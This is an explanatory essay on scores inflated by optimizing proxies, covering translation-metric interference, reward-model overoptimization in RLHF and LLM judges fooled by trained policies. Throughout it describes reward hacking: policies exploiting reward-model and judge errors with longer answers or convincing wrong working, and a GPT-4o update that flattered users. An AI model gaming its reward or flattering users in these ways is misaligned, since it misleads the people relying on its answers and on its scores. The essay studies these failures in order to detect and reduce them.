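# Alignment Results Scored on the Quantity They Were Trained to Optimize

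## Why a score can rise without the thing it stands for

Researchers train a machine-learning model by adjusting it in many small steps to raise or lower a number called the training objective. This number is usually a proxy, meaning a measurable substitute for the target property, which is what the researchers want. A laboratory may want helpful answers, accurate translations or true explanations of what goes on inside a model, but these are hard to measure, and training requires a number that a computer can calculate millions of times. Papers on AI alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) and on interpretability (working out how those systems produce their outputs) often report success as a rise in the same number that training pushed up. Such a rise shows that the training procedure worked, but not that the target property improved.

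In machine translation, for example, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) described a system trained partly by reinforcement learning in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Automatic graders score the system's translations, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. They combined several scores into the reward to bring the system closer to both human preferences and evaluation metrics, and reported substantial improvements in translation quality. They also entered the system in the yearly competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where the organizers ranked entries by automatic metrics and then had people rate the leading ones.

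*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a translation system came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters ranked it lower. From English to Japanese it had the best automatic rank of all, and the raters gave it 79.9 points out of 100, behind six other systems and the human translation. The team had trained it on XCOMET, a neural network that predicts translation quality, and on GEMBA, a method that has a language model grade translations. The automatic ranking used metrics closely related to both. The organizers say only that the discrepancy "may be due to" this, and their caution is fair, since the competition did not include a version of the system trained without those rewards. But other entries also ranked lower with human raters than in the automatic ranking, and at least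 some of their builders had also used metrics in training or to choose outputs.

Among entries that followed the competition's restrictions on training, the system did best with human raters, winning ten language pairs. So some of its quality was real, but the automatic score overstated how well it compared with the other entries.

### What new examples catch and what they miss

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to hold some data back. Researchers use training data to adjust the model, and separate validation data during development to choose between versions or decide when to stop. They keep test data out of both steps and use them for the final measurement, though test data gradually become less independent as a test if researchers keep going back to them.

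Suppose someone trains a spam filter on 500 emails, and the filter picks up quirks of those emails, such as that everything from one address was spam and everything with a certain typo was not. It sorts all 500 correctly but gets only 70 percent right on 500 new ones. This is called overfitting. The filter does well on the training examples and worse on new examples under the same measure, so testing it on new data reveals the problem immediately.

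Suppose a grading program scores answers to customers' questions and rates long answers somewhat too highly. A team trains a chatbot to raise that score, and the chatbot learns to write long answers. It scores as high on 500 new questions as on the training questions, because the grader overrates length there too, but the extra paragraphs don't help the customers. This is overoptimization, in which the proxy rises, even on new examples, while the target property stalls or falls. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert describes it as a problem of measurement, not generalization.

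The WMT organizers also used new texts. They gathered recent material, including news from February 2025, and commissioned new translations of it, so memorized test sentences probably don't explain the automatic ranking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that overfitting can be treated as a special case of the wider problem, where the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples and the target is general performance. In practice they still differ, because adding examples fixes overfitting but doesn't correct a grader that overrates length.

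### Measuring the same error twice

A short calculation shows what a check needs. A method's measured score is S = U + E, where U is its true quality and E is the measurement error. Suppose that, across the methods a team might try, U and E are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and the same variance. The measurement is unbiased because its errors average zero. The team picks a method because it scored 3, and we want to estimate its true quality.

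U and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way. Given that they add up to 3, each therefore has an expected value of 1.5. The method is probably good and the measurement was probably lucky, in equal parts. When the variances differ, the general rule is

expected U, given S = s, is s × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(E)),

which Gao and colleagues prove for normal errors and, approximately, for small bounded ones. Noisier measurements deserve much heavier discounts. The essay *How much do you believe your results?* works through an imaginary program of medical trials in which the noise has three times the standard deviation of true quality. The variances then stand at 9 to 1, and a spectacular measured result of 10 means an expected quality of 1. The same proportional discount applies to every score, including those that nobody selected. Selection matters because the methods that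 people write up tend to be the high scorers, and there the discount is largest in absolute terms.

Now the team measures its method again. This is a useful check only to the extent that the second measure's errors differ from the first's. If the errors are unrelated, the second measure gives U plus a new error that averages zero, so it returns 1.5 on average, and the drop from 3 reveals the inflation. But if the second measure makes the same error E on this method, it returns U + E, which is 3 again, and the team will believe that its result held up. If the two errors have equal variance and correlation ρ, the second measure returns 1.5 + 1.5ρ on average. At a correlation of one half that is 2.25, so half of the inflation remains.

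Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied this effect in translation and called it metric interference. They had a model write 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English text and used COMET, a neural metric, to pick the output. Compared with the model's ordinary output, the average COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38. Two related metrics that weren't used to pick the output also rose, CometKiwi from 81.23 to 81.95 and XCOMET from 87.27 to 87.95. But chrF, a simpler metric that counts the character sequences a translation shares with a human one, fell from 43.23 to 39.75.

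The fall in chrF does not prove that the translations got worse, because chrF has errors of its own and earlier studies found that people prefer translations picked this way. But metrics related to COMET could not have shown how much of the gain was real, and when Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with human ratings from the 2024 competition, they found the same kind of distortion. Using a metric less directly gave better results. They used CometKiwi to choose 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, and the resulting model scored higher than one trained on a random sample on every metric they tried, including chrF (26.57 against 24.36). That gain looks real, though its size as measured by CometKiwi is still suspect.

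Averaging several metrics does not help when they all miss the same error. Shy-hunyuan-MT again had the best automatic rank for translation from English into Egyptian Arabic, based on an average of five metrics, but human raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100, compared with 78.5 for the human translation. Kocmi and colleagues noticed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that metrics with no label for the target language would probably miss. Systems can also get such low human scores for reasons other than training on metrics. Command R7B, which had one of the worst automatic ranks among the rated systems, got 3.7.

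Human evaluators can also share a training objective's errors. Lambert recounts that OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model endorsed nearly anything users told it. The training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, the update did well on standard benchmarks, and users in a trial preferred it. Expert testers thought it "felt off", but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. The ratings and the trial presumably both measured what pleased users in the moment, so the trial would have been a poor check on the ratings.

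### Goodhart's law

The gap between 3 and 1.5 is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. The calculation shows the regressional one, in which selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. This affects every inexact measure, but Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls it "by far the most benign" of the four, because the option with the highest score is still the best bet. The team in the example was right to pick the method that scored 3, and its only mistake would be to report 3 as the method's true value.

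This problem can be worse in training than in a comparison of finished methods. A team that compares ten methods takes whatever errors they happen to have, but a training procedure makes thousands of changes to a single model, each in a direction that raises S. It has no separate access to U and E, so if exploiting the grader's errors raises the score more easily than doing better work, most of the gain will come from the errors.

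The search can also take the model to a region where the proxy no longer works at all. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the extremal type. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with answer length. Longer answers may always have been better in the data a grader learned from, so the grader learns to favor length, and that rule fails once answers grow longer than any in those data. In their model, the regressional mechanism alone would let true quality keep rising with the score, only more slowly. In their experiments on reward models (models that learn to score answers from preference data), true quality rose and then fell, so either the noise had a different shape than the model assumed or another mechanism was at work. They attribute the fall mostly to the extremal mechanism.

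El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a score depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization does not advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Long tails make the strong form more likely.

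The other two mechanisms need someone to intervene. In the causal type, a person raises the score without advancing the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades. In the adversarial type, another agent exploits the measure for its own aims.

### Kinds of check

Researchers have five main ways to test whether a higher score reflects a better model. They can score it on new examples of the same kind, which removes any gain specific to the training examples. They can test it on a new distribution, such as other topics or languages, where habits that raised the score only on the training material no longer help. They can judge the same outputs with a different measure, such as human ratings, whose errors have a different source. They can use a planted ground truth, which means building a test system whose right answer they already know and checking whether the method recovers it. They can also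 run a null baseline, which applies the same measurement to something that should fail it, such as a random or untrained version of the model, to see how high a bad model can score.

CometKiwi compares a translation with the source text but does not check which language the translation is in, so Kocmi and colleagues feared that a system could score well by copying the source. They ran what amounts to a null baseline by scoring copied source text, which got 0.23, while the human translations got 0.55. The metric passed, and the 0.23 gives a floor for reading other scores. But a null baseline tests only the failure it was designed for, and passing this one did not protect the ranking from output in the wrong variety of Arabic.

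Researchers can also plan for these problems before they have a result to defend. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one fixed metric, an earlier version of CometKiwi, only to pick the best of several candidate translations. It evaluates the results with five other metrics and, for English to Japanese, with human raters. One of the five, XCOMET, belongs to the same family as the selecting metric, so its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from the raters or the simple overlap metrics.

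None of this is a reason to distrust a score when the objective is itself the goal. If a mathematician wants a proof of a stated theorem, and a proof-checking program accepts one that an AI system found, the program's verdict is not a proxy for anything else. E is zero, even though the system's developers trained it to obtain that verdict. The statement may still not express what the mathematician had in mind. Lossless file compression is an intermediate case. If users want only small files, the byte count needs no second measure, but it has to come from files that were not used to train the program.

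## Reward-model scores after training on human preferences

Unlike the translation teams, who could train on existing metrics, chatbot developers have no ready-made metric for a helpful answer. They first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The easiest way to report progress is to give the chatbot's average reward-model score, which is also what the training optimizes.

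Developers still track the reward-model score during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a language model into an assistant, plots the score on held-out prompts every five training steps. Held-out prompts can reveal overfitting to the training prompts, but the same reward model grades them, so the score alone can't show whether the assistant is exploiting that model's errors. With one set of training prompts, the score rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

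### From comparisons to a policy

Developers usually start from a language model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples. They have it write two answers to each of many prompts and ask people which answer is better. They then fit a reward model, usually another language model altered to return a single number r for a prompt and an answer. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

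P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

When two answers have equal reward-model scores, the predicted chance that people prefer either one is 50 percent. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 percent predicted chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88 percent chance. Training lowers the average of log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), which is small when the answer that people chose scores well above the one they rejected.

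The chatbot in training is called the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the policy more likely to write the kinds of answers that score highly. Best-of-n sampling is simpler and leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, as the translation systems did.

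Finally, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy is trained on

r(answer) − c × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the answer, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model rarely wrote. If the policy always gives one answer that the starting model gave once in 1,000 tries, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n sampling the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

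The penalty is there because the reward model learned from the starting model's answers and may misjudge very different ones, as in extremal Goodhart. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization to the growing mismatch between the answers the reward model learned from and the ones it scores during training.

### The gold-reward experiment

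Measuring this with people is expensive. Distinguishing a 55 percent win rate from an even split takes roughly 400 comparisons, and a curve needs many such points for every reward model. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, which had no part in that optimization.

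This is a planted ground truth. Inside the experiment, the gold score is the right answer by definition, so any gap between it and the proxy score is the proxy's error. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
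- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α is the gain from optimization, and β is how quickly that gain wears off. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting point.

The gold score peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). The whole gain is gone by d = α/β, twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the score peaks at β exp(α/β − 1) when d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

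With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats that takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Suppose the proxy score follows the same kind of curve with α = 1 and β = 0.05. (Gao and colleagues found much lower values of β for proxy scores, though the formula fitted those less well.) At 1,400 samples the proxy score is 2.19. At 60,000 samples the divergence is 10 nats, the proxy score has risen to 2.66, and the gold score has fallen to 1.16. A team that tracked only the proxy score would report a 22 percent improvement, even though it had used 43 times as many samples and the answers were slightly worse.

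Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. The formula then predicted the results when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000.

Larger reward models were more robust to optimization. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed while β fell, so the peak came later and was higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to train on, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Size also mattered in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models. Policies trained against a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

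Policy size made less difference than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. I would not conclude from this that today's more capable models are no better at exploiting a reward model, because the comparison covered only two sizes of GPT-3-era model, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might break down once models can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

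In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", the KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given divergence, but not the gold score, so its effect on true quality was the same as stopping training early. According to the paper, this result could depend heavily on the training settings. Later experiments have had more favorable results with the penalty.

### Putting off the peak

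A policy can raise its score by finding answers that one reward model overrates, but a second reward model may not overrate the same answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this idea in a similar gold-reward setup, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They trained five proxies on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. In some runs they also mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies.

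In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, neither using the lowest score nor penalizing disagreement led to overoptimization, with or without the mislabeling. Using the plain mean did lead to overoptimization on the noisy labels, since one badly mistaken proxy can raise the average. Final gold scores were up to about 30 percent higher than with single reward models on clean labels, and up to about 75 percent higher on noisy ones. With PPO, preventing overoptimization with either of the first two methods also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model required a penalty 20 times as strong, which considerably reduced performance.

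Those gains held up on a check outside the training objective. But taking the lowest of five proxy scores protects the policy only if at least one proxy scores the answer correctly, and proxies that share a base model and training data will share some errors.

Another approach is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated the expected benefit, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. If a distance d is split into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, every round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), for a total of d(α − β log d + β log k). The gain over a single round is βd log k, so going from one round to two helps more than going from three to four.

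Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a policy of 410 million. Each round added gold-labeled comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats, meaning the policy did worse than with no optimization. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even at high divergences when they restarted the policy from the original model each round. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, and most methods gained little after the third round.

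That flattening only loosely resembles the log k in the formula, because the most reliable variant restarted from the original model instead of continuing from the previous policy. Policies that continued from an overoptimized predecessor often failed to recover. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every variant.

More data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tuned the number of samples for each proxy and recorded the highest gold score. That score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, the rate they had derived from a simple mathematical model. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against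 0.992), so the exact form is uncertain, but a straight line fitted badly (0.571). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40 percent. Their mathematical model also implies that the divergence a team can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of its data.

Developers can also change the reward itself. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with ordinary PPO. The proxy score kept rising, but after one pass through the data, a language-model judge preferred the policy's answers to the starting model's in 0.37 percent of comparisons on a standard benchmark. The average answer had more than doubled in length. They then subtracted a reference answer's score from the proxy score and compressed the result to between 0 and 1, so that raising an already high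 score added almost nothing to the reward. With this change, the length-adjusted win rate was 70.8 percent. A stronger KL penalty also lowered the proxy score and raised the win rate, so it helped more in that setting than Gao and colleagues had found.

### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons closely resembles its training objective. Training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's, and accuracy measures how often the chosen answer scores higher on new pairs. High accuracy rules out overfitting, but the new pairs contain mostly ordinary answers, and training a policy against the reward model will involve a search for unusual ones.

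Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. They compared each proxy's accuracy with how much of the possible gold improvement its policy achieved. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helped predict improvement, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies.

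Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, examined the same question for reward models in practical use. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished questions from real users, and in most of it the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. They also used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with results on these tests, at 0.87. But picking the best of 16 answers is close to picking the best of four, and by the formula above it moves only 1.8 nats from the starting model.

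They then trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Eight, matched to the policy | 55.5 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| One more, matched | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Three weak ones, matched | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Five, not matched | 65.8 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

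"Matched", or on-policy, means that the reward model comes from the same family of models as the policy and was trained on comparisons from similar prompts. Among the eight good matched models, a 13-point difference in benchmark score made almost no difference to the resulting policy, and the model with the lowest score produced the best policy. The highest scorer of all 17, at 72.6, came from a different branch of the family and produced a policy barely better than the starting one. The weak reward models, some of which Malik and colleagues had deliberately trained on flipped labels, did score low on the benchmark. They conclude that a team should copy the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

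I think the narrow range among the eight slightly understates their differences. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) from each set of runs, so a policy that peaked and then collapsed would look as good as one that stayed at its peak. Their tasks also test skills, so two policies with equal average scores could differ in how much people like their answers.

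*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations with PPO results of 0.03 and 0.14 for two existing datasets and 0.37 for its own. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted growing shares of the training labels and found that standard accuracy barely changed even as the useful signal halved. With half the labels corrupted, choosing answers by reward was no better than choosing at random, yet the proxy score still rose steadily with more samples. This result is a good null baseline because it shows that a team should expect a rising proxy score even from a useless reward model.

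Accuracy may not reveal the problem because a reward model can choose the right answer for a bad reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Two of these models had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences (74.1 percent for Qwen3-14B and 74.7 percent for RRM-32B). They used each model to train the same policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On tests of mathematics, coding and general assistance, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

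They then compared the reward models' written reasons with reference explanations. In one illustration, a reply to someone upset about a failed presentation is better because it is sympathetic, but the reward model chooses it for its bullet points. A policy trained on that judgement could learn to write bullet points. When RRM-32B chose correctly on HelpSteer3, its reasons did not match the reference 59 percent of the time, against 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. Across the reward models they used for training, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated with the quality of the resulting policy at only r = 0.366, while the share of cases with both the right choice and matching reasons correlated at r = 0.947. Two other datasets gave similar contrasts.

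The contrast is less solid than it looks because the correlations come from only seven reward models and the collapse with RRM-32B strongly affects them. Without RRM-32B, the published scores give correlations of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for accuracy with matching reasons. Checking reasons was useful because it caught a failure that accuracy had missed, but one failure does not show that accuracy is generally a poor guide. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them, though Lai and colleagues did compare its judgements with those of human annotators.

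Their other result is more directly about using scores as training targets. When they trained Qwen3-14B further to make correct choices, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but the share of correct choices with mismatched reasons also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. When they rewarded it only for correct choices with matching reasons, accuracy reached 76.3 percent and the mismatched share fell to 29.2 percent. The policy trained with this last version averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 with the accuracy-only version and 53.9 before training. All of the gain over the starting model came from three benchmarks of general assistance, and the policy did slightly worse than before on the other five, which tested mathematics, science, coding and precise instruction following.

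### The missing human check

The gold scorer in these experiments is a model trained on human preferences, and it has errors of its own. If it overrates confident or lengthy answers, a proxy trained on its labels will learn to do the same, the policy will exploit the error, and both scores will rise. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup leaves out the gap between labels and what people want, and that reward models tend to resemble one another. Four years later, Aouad and colleagues still list tests with human preferences as future work. The experiments are good evidence that optimizing against a learned proxy eventually fails, but they are probably a poor guide to how soon it would fail if people replaced the gold scorer.

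Some recent papers include small-scale human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that two human experts found gains from a more robust reward model in a blind comparison, as did the automatic judge. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-experts compared answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The paper describes this as a diagnostic check, not a statistically powered evaluation.

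The two experts' ratings make it more likely that the gains from the more robust reward model are real. But both comparisons used finished models that the researchers expected to be good, so they can't show when people would start to prefer an earlier version.

Human ratings also have weaknesses. Wu secretly swapped people's stated preferences between two texts, and they failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps, which suggests that many of these preferences are not firmly held. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing, so factual questions need raters with the time and knowledge to check the answers.

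The missing experiment could be run with 4,000 human judgements, with 400 blind comparisons against the starting model at each of ten checkpoints from a single training run. That is 4% of the 100,000 labels that the gold model supplied in 2022. The results would show roughly where human preference starts to fall while the reward-model score is still rising.

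## Win rates when the judge is also the trainer

Developers can skip training a reward model and ask an existing language model, known as an LLM judge, to grade the answers. A judge needs no new human comparisons and can grade answers to open-ended questions that have no answer key. Researchers use LLM judges both to supply the reward during training and to evaluate the finished model.

A judge reads the user's request, one or two answers and some grading rules. In pointwise grading, it scores a single answer, for example from 0 to 9. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two answers, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against a fixed baseline. If ties count as half, a model that wins 60 comparisons out of 100 and ties 10 has a win rate of 65 percent. The win rate depends on the baseline and the judge as well as on the model.

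Even the order in which a judge sees the answers can change its verdict. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of open models from 2024 judge one another's answers to 194 prompts, showing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4 percent of pairs. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict half the time, so these judges were following position to some extent, and they chose the first answer 78 percent of the time. Counting a reversed verdict as a tie cancels this effect, but it also discards whatever the judge could tell about those pairs.

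Judging and training can overlap in three ways. A policy may have trained against the same judge that scores it, or a model related to the judge may have generated its training data. Even a judge with no connection to the training may have the same weaknesses as the one that supplied the reward.

### An answer key hidden from the judge

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote several answers to each grade-school math problem and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model to write more like the accepted ones. A program then checked the final number in each of the model's answers to 1,319 new problems against an answer key that neither the judge nor the training procedure had used.

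Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938 during training, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The gap between the two was already 0.51 before training and widened to 0.74.

Zhou also ran a control that rewarded answers for matching the answer key and kept the algorithm and data the same. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap moved by less than 0.01. With the judge's verdict as the reward, the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat, so the inflation came from the judge. The wrong answers that passed after training had tidy working and bad arithmetic. They were shorter on average than those that passed before training, so the inflation wasn't simply due to longer answers.

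An accuracy of 20 percent is artificially low for this model, because Zhou made it answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. But a similar gap appeared in ordinary programming tasks without any training. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true rate by 0.20 for a single program and by 0.588 when the judge picked the best of 16. The share of programs that really worked rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. When the math experiment was repeated with a Gemma model, the pass rate rose in only three of five runs, so training does not always lead a policy to exploit its judge's errors.

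### Why accurate models are less exposed

Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and m its false-negative rate (the share of right answers it rejects). The judge passes a(1 − m) of all answers because they are right and it recognizes them, and (1 − a)f because they are wrong and it misses the error. Adding these gives the pass rate, and subtracting the accuracy a leaves

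gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m.

Before training, accuracy (a) was 0.209, f was 0.651 and the false-negative rate (m) was about 0.036. The formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.507, matching the gap Zhou observed. After training, in the run with the mildest inflation, f was 0.906 and a was about 0.20, giving a gap of roughly 0.72. Nearly all of the increase came from f, since a and m barely changed.

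Since f cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. The gap can be at most 0.80 for a policy that is right 20 percent of the time, and at most 0.16 for one that is right 84 percent of the time. When Zhou let the model reason before answering a harder set of math problems, its accuracy was 0.836 and the gap after training was 0.086.

The judge still accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers in that setting, but there were fewer of them. A small gap makes the average score more believable, but it would not reassure someone who relies on the judge to catch the remaining mistakes. Developers probably need judges most on hard tasks without answer keys, where accuracy tends to be low.

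### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve each of 128 problems itself and reject the answer if in doubt, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and to accept only a match. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

A judge can be misled by fluent working if it only scores the answer in front of it. If it has reached its own answer independently, it can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. This judge got 7 percent of the problems wrong when it solved them without seeing the policy's answer. When it was told to solve the problem as a judge, its false-positive rate was 0.719, about ten times that limit, so it was not solving the problems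 independently.

Besides changing the order of steps, the second procedure replaces a general verdict with a strict match. In the repeat with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens (pieces of words), while the judge that solved the problem first could write 2,048, enough to reason at length. The extra computation may explain some of the improvement there.

The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare and a judge that can do the task. On the programming problems, having the judge commit to a solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. When Zhou used a judge of this kind as the training reward for math, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy still stayed flat, so removing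 the false reward was not enough to teach it to solve more problems.

### Different judges, same mistakes

Researchers often use a judge from another developer as a check. Zhou had several judges score the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers from before and after training. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48 percent of the wrong answers from before training and 57 percent of those from after. Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate rose from 76 to 92 percent, and that of a larger Qwen judge, with 14 billion parameters, rose from 57 to 77 percent. The Llama and Gemma judges had no part in the training, yet the policy's errors became more convincing to both, though the increase was much smaller for Llama than for the original judge.

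Zhou then combined the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges and accepted an answer only if all three did. This panel still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers in one run and 65 percent on average over three runs. If the judges' errors in that one run had been independent, the figure would have been 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47 percent. The strictest judge alone accepted 57 percent, so adding the other two barely lowered the rate.

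Training against Zhou's panel worked less well than training against Coste and colleagues' reward models. The share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, and the share accepted by a fourth judge not used in training rose from 56 to 85 percent.

A short formula shows how much a panel loses when its members err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine judges from seven model families with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

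k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7 percent of the time and its best member 84.2 percent. A panel can still be a reasonable choice for a team without human labels, because the team wouldn't know which member was best. But even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time.

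Shared errors can also distort comparisons between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would give the same answer.

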